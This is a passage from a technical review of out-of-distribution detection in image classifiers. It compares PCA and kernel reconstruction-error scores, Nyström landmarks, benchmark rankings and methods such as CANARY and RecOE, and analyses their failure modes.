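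The last row comes from a longer version of the work, which *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted in 2026. The 2024 storage figure counted the subspace and the mean but not the random directions. At eight bytes per number, 4,096 directions with 2,048 entries each occupy 64 MiB, which is exactly the difference between 29 and 93. The higher figures therefore better reflect what a working detector needs. By those figures, the detector is still about 34 times as fast as nearest-neighbor search and needs about 1/220 of the storage.

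### The 2024 kernel comparison

Fang and colleagues ran several kernels on the ResNet50, with and without rescaling, to test whether both steps were necessary. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences between entries instead of the squared distance. The polynomial kernel raises the inner product plus a constant to a power. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the four standard ImageNet OOD sets.

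| Kernel | Original features | Features of length one |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear PCA) | 57.46 | 83.86 |
| Polynomial | 47.22 | 77.95 |
| Laplacian | 50.17 | 80.60 |
| Gaussian | 50.60 | 87.53 |

Rescaling raised AUROC by at least 26 points in every row. Of the three nonlinear kernels, only the Gaussian improved on rescaling alone.

The cosine-Gaussian detector also beat nearest neighbors on all four OOD sets, averaging 87.5% against 85.0%. Cosine PCA, which averaged 83.9%, did not. The energy score still beat the cosine-Gaussian detector on SUN (85.9% against 83.7%) and Places (82.9% against 78.9%).

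### Why the plain Gaussian kernel failed

An AUROC of 50.6% is surprising because Ndiour and colleagues got good results with a Gaussian kernel on unscaled CIFAR features. Their tests differed from this one in kernel width, feature length and whether each class had a separate fit.

Kernel width is the most likely cause of the plain Gaussian kernel's poor results. The kernel had an AUROC between 50.3% and 50.8% on every OOD set, and an FPR95 between 94.5% and 95.2%. A score that carries no information about the input would give similar results, and a very narrow kernel produces such a score. A very wide kernel would have behaved like plain PCA, which reached 87.8% on Textures.

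The size of the features makes such a mistake easy. Guan and colleagues estimated an average squared centered length of at least 393 for ImageNet features in a ResNet50, so the average squared distance between two random training features is at least 786. After rescaling, the squared distance can't exceed 2, because ReLU features have no negative entries. With $\gamma=1$, the kernel value is at least 0.135 for two rescaled features, but for two original features at a squared distance of 786 it is $e^{-786}$, which is effectively zero. Fang and colleagues do not state the width they used for the plain Gaussian kernel. If they kept one that suited rescaled features, the kernel would fail for this reason.

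Differences in feature length probably matter too, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because plain PCA still worked on Textures. A Gaussian kernel of a suitable width might therefore do better than 50.6% on the original features but still do much worse than the cosine-Gaussian kernel.

Fitting each class separately makes the task easier because features within a class are more alike. But the cosine-Gaussian detector also used one subspace for all 1,000 classes and reached 87.5%, so pooling the classes does not alone make a Gaussian kernel fail. Ndiour and colleagues also measured pre-image error, which, unlike kernel-space error, does not level off far from the data.

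The random approximation may have contributed as well. In the extended version, a different approximation raised AUROC on Textures from 48.0% to 86.7% for the polynomial kernel on original features. The corresponding result for the plain Gaussian kernel can't be used to test this explanation because it contains an error. Its average FPR95 is 38.15% and its average AUROC is 35.44%, but an FPR95 that low implies an AUROC of at least 58.8%.

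### Curvature or feature length?

The cosine step removes the length of each feature vector and then fits a flat subspace, so its success is not evidence that in-distribution features lie on a curved surface. The step accounts for 26.4 of the 30.1 AUROC points that separate plain PCA from the cosine-Gaussian detector, and for a smaller share of the FPR95 difference, 26.0 of 35.8 points.

Guan and colleagues' linear correction divides the error by the feature's length after the fit and gives nearly the same results as the cosine kernel. Fang and colleagues combined each error with four existing scores, using Guan and colleagues' multiplication rule. The table gives average AUROC in percent for the ImageNet ResNet50.

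| Existing score | Alone | With error divided by length | With cosine error | With cosine-Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.99 | 84.60 | 84.83 | 88.02 |
| Energy | 86.17 | 88.81 | 89.42 | 92.61 |
| BATS | 90.69 | 92.56 | 93.01 | 94.34 |
| ReAct | 92.95 | 95.76 | 95.49 | 95.98 |

The linear repair and the cosine kernel differ by at most 0.6 points. The Gaussian step adds 3.2 points to the cosine result with softmax or energy, but only 0.5 with ReAct.

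Rescaling also helps detectors that use no kernel. Müller and Hein traced the uneven results of the Mahalanobis score across ImageNet models to large variations in feature length, and found that rescaling largely fixed the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the score was sound in principle but the geometry of the original features was unfavorable. The same may be true of plain PCA.

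Even the gain from the Gaussian step may not come from modeling curvature, because a Gaussian kernel also flags features that lie inside the linear subspace but far from the training data. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this explanation. With a ResNet-18, cosine PCA averaged 91.2%, nearest neighbors 94.2% and the cosine-Gaussian detector 95.0%. Nearest-neighbor search thus achieved most of the same improvement over cosine PCA without fitting a surface. The Gaussian step also adds little when training already organizes features by angle. On networks trained with a contrastive loss, it raised AUROC from 92.2% to 92.9% on ImageNet and from 98.1% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10.

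*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that replacing its method's linear PCA directions with those of the cosine kernel made little difference to predicting a classifier's mistakes on familiar images. This is consistent with the length explanation if familiar images differ less in feature length from one another than from OOD images.

One result in the extended version suggests that a nonlinear fit can help without rescaling. A small autoencoder trained to reconstruct the penultimate features reached an average AUROC of 82.8%, compared with 57.5% for plain PCA. The published training formula uses the original features. If the experiment did too, nonlinear reconstruction improved on plain PCA by nearly as much as rescaling did. Running the plain Gaussian kernel at a range of widths suited to the original distances would test this directly.

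### A problem in the exact-kernel formula

Fang and colleagues also computed the error from a full kernel matrix, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and reported worse detection than with the explicit mappings. This should not happen for the cosine kernel, because rescaling is an exact mapping and both calculations must give the same errors if they use the same training images and components.

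Their formula for the error is

$$e(z)=\lVert A^\top k_z\rVert$$

where $k_z$ lists the kernel values between the new feature and the training features, and the columns of $A$ are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. The standard kernel PCA formulas, which N'konzi and Klus also set out, lead to a different result:

$$E(z)^2=\sum_{l\ \text{dropped}}\frac{(a_l\cdot\tilde k_z)^2}{\kappa_l}+R(z)^2$$

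Here $\tilde k_z$ is the centered version of $k_z$, and $a_l$ is a unit eigenvector of the centered kernel matrix with positive eigenvalue $\kappa_l$. The term $R(z)$ is the length of the part of the mapped feature that lies outside the span of the centered training data.

The published formula leaves out the centering, the division by $\kappa_l$ and the term $R(z)$. Without the division, it multiplies each dropped coordinate by $\sqrt{\kappa_l}$. This gives the most weight to the dropped directions in which familiar features vary most. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, found that low-variance directions can be especially useful for detection.

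Leaving out $R(z)$ can hide an anomaly completely. In the circle example with the squared kernel, the anomaly (2, 0) has centered kernel values of 2, 0, −2 and 0. Both dropped eigenvectors are orthogonal to this list, so the formula would return an error of zero even with centering. The true squared error is 4.5, all of it from the component outside the span of the training data in feature space.

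How much this matters depends on the kernel. For the cosine kernel, the features of 5,000 images can span all 512 dimensions of the layer, which would make $R(z)$ zero. $R(z)$ could still be substantial if the features are rank-deficient, as they were in Ndiour and colleagues' ResNet-18. For the cosine-Gaussian kernel, the mapped space has infinitely many dimensions, so a new feature almost always has a part outside the span.

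The omissions could therefore explain the weaker results if the experiment followed the formula as printed. The extended version repeats the formula but reports only a marginal gap between exact and approximate errors, so the code may not follow the formula. Either way, the 2024 comparison is good evidence that explicit mappings require less computation, but not that they detect out-of-distribution inputs better.

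### The Nyström method and low-energy landmarks

The extended version adds a second approximation, the Nyström method, which builds the mapping from training data instead of random directions. It selects $M$ training features $t_1,\dots,t_M$ as landmarks and computes the kernel matrix between them. If that matrix has eigenvectors $V$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda$, the mapping is

$$\phi(z)=\Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top\,[k(z,t_1),\dots,k(z,t_M)]^\top$$

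The inner product of two mapped features equals the exact kernel value whenever one of them is a landmark. For other pairs it approximates the kernel value, with an accuracy that depends on how well the landmarks cover the data.

Fang and colleagues use the 2,048 training images on which the classifier is least confident as landmarks. They call these images "low-energy", but under Liu and colleagues' earlier definition, which has the opposite sign, the same images have the highest energy. Selecting them requires the classifier's logits but no labels or OOD data.

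The choice of landmarks had a large effect on the ImageNet ResNet50:

| Landmarks | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident images | 83.79% | 58.23% |
| Random images | 87.17% | 49.94% |
| Least confident images | 91.02% | 38.15% |

Random landmarks did about as well as random Fourier features (87.53%), with half as many dimensions. The improvement in AUROC therefore comes from choosing uncertain images as landmarks, not from the Nyström method itself. It was largest on SUN and Places, while on Textures the least confident landmarks and random landmarks both reached 97.41%. Scoring also became faster, taking 0.212 ms per image and using 83 MiB of storage.

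Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better coverage of the familiar data. Random landmarks cluster where training images are common and leave gaps near the edges of the data. Familiar images in those gaps get large errors, so the operator has to set a high threshold to accept them. Landmarks near the edges reduce those errors, so the threshold can be lower and fewer OOD images pass.

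This argument explains why familiar images have small errors, but not why OOD images would have large ones. A feature close to a landmark can't have an error much larger than the landmark's, but a feature far from every landmark may not have a large error. The Nyström mapping keeps only the part of a mapped feature that lies in the span of the landmarks. With a single landmark, $\phi(z)$ is just the kernel value $k(z,t_1)$. If $\gamma=1$ and the feature is at a right angle to the landmark, that value is 0.135, so the error is computed from only 1.8% of the feature's squared length in the full mapped space.

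This suggests another reason why uncertain landmarks help. OOD images probably resemble uncertain training images more than confident ones, so uncertain landmarks may preserve more of what makes OOD features unusual. Consistent with this, confident landmarks gave almost the same results as the cosine kernel alone on every OOD set. No experiment has distinguished this explanation from the coverage argument.

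The new landmarks also change a conclusion from the 2024 comparison. With them, the cosine-Laplacian kernel reached 86.7%, above the 83.9% of the cosine kernel alone. The random approximation therefore partly explains its earlier result of 80.6%.

### Results across networks and layers

The next table uses results from the extended version to compare both approximations of the cosine-Gaussian kernel with other detectors. The figures are average AUROC in percent. The last column gives the best of the other detectors in each comparison.

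| Network and familiar data | Nearest neighbors | Random Fourier features | Nyström, uncertain landmarks | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 85.01 | 87.53 | 91.02 | 88.24 |
| ResNet50 with contrastive training, ImageNet | 90.91 | 92.86 | 94.94 | 93.16 |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, ImageNet | 86.65 | 87.34 | 88.92 | 91.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 94.95 | 95.25 | 94.15 |

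The first row excludes detectors that clip features, such as ReAct. ReAct reaches 92.95% on the same network, more than the Nyström detector alone. Combining the two gives 96.79%, the highest average in the comparison, with an FPR95 of 15.26%.

The kernels were less successful on the vision transformer, where the Mahalanobis score on rescaled features, which uses no kernel, reached an AUROC of 91.28%. Fang and colleagues report a new best result from combining their two approximations, but it is the best only on FPR95, which fell to 32.20%. The combination's AUROC was 88.59%, lower than the Nyström version's alone, and on Textures it was only 78.08%.

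They also applied the detectors to the outputs of ResNet50's four main blocks. The Nyström version reached 67.9%, 68.3%, 80.5% and 91.0%, in order from the block nearest the input to the one nearest the output. The layers farther from the output gave much worse results, although Ndiour and colleagues had recommended kernels mainly for such layers. The experiment has no linear score at the same layers, so it does not show where a kernel improves detection the most.

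### Learning the kernel

Fang and colleagues tuned the kernel width by hand, which they describe as a limitation, and they give no rule for choosing it without OOD data. The Nyström version is more sensitive to the width than the random version, and it needs to keep over 99% of the variance to work well. In the appendix to the extended version of the paper, they test two ways of learning the kernel from labeled training images.

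One method learns a weight for each random Fourier feature so that images of the same class get high kernel values and images of different classes get low ones. Many weights become zero, and dropping those features makes the mapping smaller. With weights learned from 10% of the training features, the method kept 1,961 random features and reached an AUROC of 87.85%, compared with 87.53% for the original 4,096. The main benefit was therefore a mapping less than half the size.

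The other method learns the Gaussian kernel's parameters by fitting a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose predictions depend on a kernel, to the class labels. This raised the AUROC of random Fourier features to 89.84% with only 2,048 dimensions. For the Nyström version, AUROC rose from 91.02% to 92.51% and FPR95 fell from 38.15% to 32.34%. Class labels can therefore help find a better kernel than the hand-tuned one, even though the original detector does not need them.

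Neither objective measures how well the kernel separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. Fang and colleagues suggest using outliers during learning to address this. Shen and colleagues do this for a linear subspace, learning it from outlier data using the reconstruction error.

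## Where reconstruction scores fail, and how they rank in independent tests

A reconstruction error measures how far a feature lies from a surface fitted to the features of in-distribution inputs. The error can be small for an out-of-distribution input or large for an in-distribution one, even after rescaling gives all features the same length.

### Unfamiliar features inside the subspace

Every feature in the principal subspace has zero error, wherever in the subspace it lies. It may lie far out along a kept direction, as (30, 1, 0.1) nearly did in the three-feature example, or between classes. A subspace fitted to all classes usually passes close to the class means, and therefore close to the lines that join them. An image with both cat and truck traits could produce a feature halfway between those two means, where no training image lies, and still get a low error.

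Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared using one subspace for all classes with using the subspace of the class that the network predicts. They measured results by AUGRC, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar but accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. On the convolutional network VGG-13, switching to the predicted class's subspace lowered the AUGRC of the linear reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons, by 38.6 points on average. On fine-tuned vision transformers, it lowered the AUGRC in 26 of 32 comparisons, by 11.6 points on average. Taking the smallest error over all the class subspaces did almost as well. By comparison, replacing features with their predicted-class reconstructions changed the energy score's AUGRC on VGG-13 by 0.2 points.

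The kernel error did not differ significantly between shared and predicted-class subspaces on either type of network. This fits Mika and colleagues' finding that a single kernel model can represent separate clusters.

Class subspaces still miss features far out along a kept direction, which a Gaussian kernel or an added Mahalanobis term would catch.

### New objects with familiar features

If a network maps images of a dog and a cat to the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both, whatever subspace or kernel is used.

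Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is to be expected, because a classifier is trained to distinguish its known classes from one another, not from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network only had to separate cats from vehicles, and the traits it used for that probably apply to dogs as well. The experiment did not test reconstruction error, but that score would be computed from the same overlapping features.

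They argue more generally that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether a feature is far from the training features, and a confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. An ambiguous but familiar image can therefore score as out-of-distribution, and a new object can score as in-distribution.

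Li and colleagues estimated the best result any feature-based detector could achieve by training a linear classifier on labeled examples of both familiar and OOD features, which a real detector would not have. They tested four ImageNet networks, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD sets. Even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder sets. They call the gap between 100% and its AUROC "irreducible error". For ImageNet-OOD, the gap was still over five points with the largest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

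Choosing the right directions is also hard. Li and colleagues ran PCA on in-distribution and OOD features together, then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the choice did not transfer between OOD sets. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse.

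This is a problem for any detector that fixes its directions in advance, including FRE. FRE also scores the trailing directions of the familiar data, whereas the useful directions in this experiment were the leading ones of the pooled data. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because OOD images add their own variance to the pool and can turn a trailing direction into a leading one. But they suggest that the success of low-variance directions on CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not reliably predict success on other test sets.

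### A better fit can detect worse

A more accurate model of familiar features can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A model centered at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also flags familiar inputs far to the left, where OOD inputs are rare. If the model's center moves very far to the left, it fits the familiar data terribly, but inputs farther to the right now get higher scores. AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible.

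They found the same conflict in the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They modeled the features with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis score does. As they changed the model's covariance step by step toward the identity matrix, it fit familiar features less well, but OOD detection steadily improved.

The ideal score is the input's likelihood under the OOD distribution divided by its likelihood under the familiar one. A detector fitted only to familiar data can estimate only the denominator. Reconstruction methods have the same limit, so a kernel that reconstructs familiar features more accurately does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better.

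### How far the argument reaches

The word "irreducible" is too strong for what the experiment measured. The gap is an estimate of how hard the problem is for linear methods, and some nonlinear detectors could do better. Reconstruction error is a nonlinear function of the feature, so it can separate some features that a linear classifier cannot. In the earlier circle example, no straight line separates the anomaly at the center from the surrounding ring of familiar features, but the kernel-space error does.

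The limit also applies only to the features being tested. Guglielmo and Masana's results suggest that information missing from the penultimate layer may still be present in an earlier one, although they needed OOD data to find the best layer.

The network can also learn from data beyond the familiar classes. In defect inspection, the features come from networks pretrained on much broader data, which encourages them to learn distinctions that a narrow classifier would ignore. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining over many classes generally helps, but point out that the errors shrink slowly as models grow.

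A detector can also be useful without being perfect. A five-point gap would still allow an AUROC of up to 95%. The argument matters most when a classifier has few classes and the new objects resemble them. It matters less for detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-10 classifier, where reconstruction errors already work well.

How similar two images look to a person does not determine how similar their features are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that a classifier may rely on texture, color or background. An image of something entirely different can get familiar features if it shares one of these cues with a known class.

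### Harmless changes that raise the error

Blur changes the feature of a familiar object without changing its label. If the change adds a vector $\delta$ to the feature, the error becomes

$$\lVert Q(z-\mu)+Q\delta\rVert$$

where $Q$ is the projection onto the residual subspace. Only the part of $\delta$ outside the principal subspace affects the error.

In the three-feature example, suppose blur moves the familiar feature (3, 1, 0.1) to (2.8, 0.9, 0.5). Its reconstruction error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the classifier's final layer ignores the third coordinate, the logits barely change and the image probably keeps its correct label, but the detector would reject it. When a real network has few classes, its final layer ignores most feature directions, so many shifts could have this effect.

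Li and colleagues argue that for many uses, a model should cope with such changes instead of flagging them. Their examples include noisy images, scans from a different hospital, and typed digits given to a model trained on handwritten ones. They note that engineers design networks to make predictions insensitive to harmless changes, such as moving an object within the frame, so using those predictions to detect the changes conflicts with that goal.

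If an operator adds blurred copies to the data used to fit the subspace, the detector becomes less sensitive to changes in the directions in which blur moves features. Anomalies in those directions also become harder to detect, as happened with SubspaceAD and rotated transistors. The operator therefore has to decide which changes are harmless before fitting, because the features alone do not contain that information.

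### Contaminated training data

PCA treats every feature in the fit as familiar. It also squares deviations, so a few distant features can have a large effect.

Contaminating 1% of the training data can disable the detector. In the three-feature example, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.01, replacing ten of 1,000 training features with unfamiliar features at (0, 0, 4) raises the variance along the third axis from 0.01 to 0.17. The first two components then account for 98.7% of the total variance instead of 99.92%, so the 99.5% rule keeps all three components and every input has an error of zero.

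Fixing the number of components at two would prevent this, but the subspace can still tilt. If the ten contaminating features are at (30, 0, 4) instead, the first principal direction turns by 3.8° toward the third axis. Their error falls from 4 to about 2, while a familiar feature at (9, 0, 0), whose error should be zero, gets an error of about 0.6.

Ten identical features are close to the worst case, and SubspaceAD's results on unlabeled photographs suggest that rare, varied anomalies do less damage. Filtering the training images can also help. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which studies how to predict a classifier's mistakes, fits its subspace only to training images that the classifier labels correctly. This excludes many mislabeled images but keeps any unfamiliar image whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction.

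### Inputs chosen to have a small error

Someone who knows the network and the fitted subspace could search for inputs that get a wrong label but a small reconstruction error. A small error limits only the part of the feature outside the principal subspace, while the label depends largely on the feature's position within it, as Kamoi and Kobayashi showed using a classifier on the leading components.

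Standard OOD tests do not measure this risk because their images were not chosen to defeat the detector. A high AUROC on SVHN or Textures is therefore not evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker.

### Rankings across networks and training methods

The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier covers 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The VGG-13 networks used three training methods that differ in how confidence is learned.

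They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data, measured with CLIP's image and text features. For the CIFAR classifiers, the near group contained TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, the middle group contained a set of house-number images and the scene sets LSUN and iSUN, and the far group contained Places365 and Textures.

The tests used improved versions of both reconstruction scores, so the results provide little evidence about plain FRE. The linear score divided the error by feature length, as Guan and colleagues proposed, and the kernel score used Fang and colleagues' cosine-Gaussian kernel with uncertain training images as landmarks. All tuning used only familiar images. This addresses one doubt about the kernel score, because Fang and colleagues had no rule for choosing the kernel width without OOD data.

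Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores for each combination of network type, training method, familiar dataset and OOD group. In each ranking, they identified a top group of scores that they could not distinguish statistically from the best one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

| OOD data | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, fine-tuned |
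|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, largest logit, NNGuide | no clear winner; linear PCA error and ViM among the best |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA error, for three of four familiar datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM, its residual alone, pNML |

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to stored training features. CTM is the largest cosine between the input's feature vector and any class's weight vector. fDBD divides the feature vector's distance to the decision boundaries by its distance from the training mean. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the final layer were updated with the new input.

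Reconstruction and residual scores were competitive at every distance on the transformers but rarely on VGG-13. When computed with the predicted class's subspace, the linear error entered two more top groups on VGG-13 and three instead of one on the transformers.

The two network types differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which one matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier favor an explanation based on neural collapse. They measured the mismatch between the class means and the classifier's weight vectors, which is zero in a fully collapsed network. The mismatch averaged 0.03 to 0.13 on VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and 0.85 to 1.27 on the transformers. They suggest that fine-tuned transformers keep variation from pretraining that simple class-based scores describe badly and kernel PCA describes well. They call this explanation exploratory. Training networks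 with controlled degrees of collapse would test it more directly.

It is more certain that the scores in the top groups belong there than that the other scores don't. The main analysis did not correct for its many pairwise comparisons. With a correction, the average top group grew from 2.8 to 5.0 scores, and kernel PCA kept its position for middle-distance data on three of the four datasets. These results are good evidence that kernel PCA was among the best scores there, but weaker evidence that the others were worse.

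The conclusion also depends on how the OOD sets are grouped. For the CIFAR-100 transformers, eight scores tied on far data when the sets were split into near and far groups. When the sets were split into three groups, kernel PCA alone did best on the middle group, and ViM and its residual did best on the far group.

The kernel's success may not extend to larger classification tasks. Across 47 pretrained ImageNet models, the Mahalanobis score on rescaled features was most often the best, in 34% of cases. Fang and colleagues also found that this score had a higher AUROC than their kernels on an ImageNet transformer.

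### Choosing a score from the network's geometry

Because no score is best in every setting, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which ones would work on a new network. Their predictor takes eight measurements of neural collapse on the training data and returns a shortlist of scores. They trained it on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist was 0.50 to 0.93 AUGRC points worse than the best of all 22 scores, while the strongest single score, used in every setting, was 2.08 to 3.56 points worse.

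Much of that gain comes from having several scores to choose from. The shortlist contained about eight scores, and only the best one counted in the test. An operator would still have to identify it. Random shortlists of the same size came within 1.38 to 1.46 points. The predictor beat them, but by a smaller margin than in the headline comparison. On fine-tuned transformers, where reconstruction scores were most competitive, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

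### A test outside image classification

*SLE-FNO* uses an OOD detector to select which extension of a network should process each input. The network predicts the stress that blood flow puts on the wall of an aneurysm, and it learns new conditions through small extensions added to the original model. The data consist of 200 baseline simulations and three new groups of ten, each with vessel shapes and flow rates outside the earlier ranges.

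The detector identified the correct group every time in most stages of the experiment. This shows that the approach can work on physical data, but each new group had only two test simulations, which is too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

### Predicting confident mistakes

A classifier can also be confidently wrong about an image from a known class. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests whether the residual helps find these mistakes. Unlike OOD detection, this task requires separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Feature-based OOD scores generally do worse at it than softmax confidence.

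The residual might still provide information that softmax confidence lacks. Near any input, softmax confidence changes along only one direction in feature space. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small movements along the other 767 directions leave it essentially unchanged.

The method, CANARY, has four steps:

1. Fit PCA to the features of correctly classified training images and remove the 512 leading components.
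2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbor among the training residuals of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on validation data.

The second step uses the residual's position as well as its length. Suppose the residuals of one class cluster around (0.3, 0). A new residual at (0, 0.3) has the same length, so FRE gives it the same score as a typical member of the class. But it lies 0.42 from the cluster's center, a difference that a nearest-neighbor distance would detect.

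The residual distribution was close to Gaussian for ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 but had much heavier tails for Swin-B and the convolutional networks. No single formula for the distribution worked best in every case, but the nearest-neighbor distance was always close to the best.

Comparing the new residual with the predicted class rather than with all classes improved AUROC by 5.6 points when the residual score was used alone. When the score was combined with confidence, the gain was only about 0.2 points, because confidence already contains most of the information about classes. The class comparison still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, where combining confidence with the version that ignored classes performed worse on ViT-B/16 than confidence alone.

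CANARY matched or improved the AUROC of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests with shifted images, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. The gains depended on how well softmax confidence already performed. Two ViT-B/16 networks that differed only in fine-tuning gained 0.42 and 0.08 points.

Replacing linear PCA with the cosine-kernel version changed the combined AUROC by at most 0.07 points across four networks. A nearest-neighbor search adapts to the local arrangement of the residuals, so the exact choice of subspace matters little. Rescaling still brings large gains in OOD detection, where the detector scores an input by the length of the residual alone.

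### RecOE and a second subspace for outliers

The detectors described so far model only familiar data. RecOE, from Shen and colleagues, also learns a subspace for auxiliary outliers, which are images that stand in for the unknown OOD data during training. It rescales each feature to length one, subtracts a separate mean for each subspace, and computes two squared reconstruction errors, $E_{\text{in}}$ for the familiar subspace and $E_{\text{aux}}$ for the outlier subspace. With higher values meaning more anomalous, the score is

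$$E_{\text{in}}(x)-E_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

A familiar image should fit the first subspace well and the second badly, so its score should be low.

RecOE is not a post-hoc method, because it fine-tunes the network while learning the two subspaces. The training loss combines the usual classification loss with three other terms. One makes each subspace reconstruct its own data. Another penalizes the network when the wrong subspace reconstructs a feature with an error below a chosen margin. The third discourages overlap between the subspaces:

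$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}=\lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}}\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared inner products between the directions of the two subspaces, and it is zero when the subspaces are at right angles. Training begins with few directions in each subspace and gradually adds more, so poorly estimated directions interfere less at the start.

Shen and colleagues report significant gains over recent methods on several benchmarks. Their method needs little additional storage, mainly for two matrices of directions. Comparing it with plain PCA on the original network changes both the score and the features, so that comparison can't isolate the second subspace's contribution.

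The difference between the errors comes closer to the probability ratio that Li and colleagues recommend. If each kind of feature is a point in its own subspace plus equal random noise, the difference compares how well the two models fit the part of the feature outside each subspace. However, it estimates that ratio only for the chosen outliers, not for every possible OOD input.

To see how the choice matters, suppose features have three coordinates and length one, both means are zero, the familiar subspace is the first axis and the outlier subspace is the second. The score is then $u_2^2-u_1^2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first two coordinates.

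| Feature | Familiar error | Outlier error | RecOE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), familiar | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0), toward the outliers | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6), toward neither | 0.36 | 1 | −0.64 |

The last two features have the same familiar error, so an ordinary reconstruction score would rank them equally. RecOE scores (0.8, 0.6, 0) higher because it deviates in the direction of the training outliers. Its score is 0.72 above the familiar feature's, twice the increase for the feature that deviates in a new direction.

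Experiments on other methods that train with outliers show a similar dependence. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble the outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the porcupines. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier photographs. Detection improved on most OOD sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs.

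That second classifier also lost more than ten points of accuracy on altered images of its known classes. RecOE may not cause the same drop, because it uses a different loss function and does not train the network to be uncertain on outliers. But it does change the features that the classifier uses, so an operator should check both OOD detection and accuracy on blurred or otherwise altered images of the known classes.
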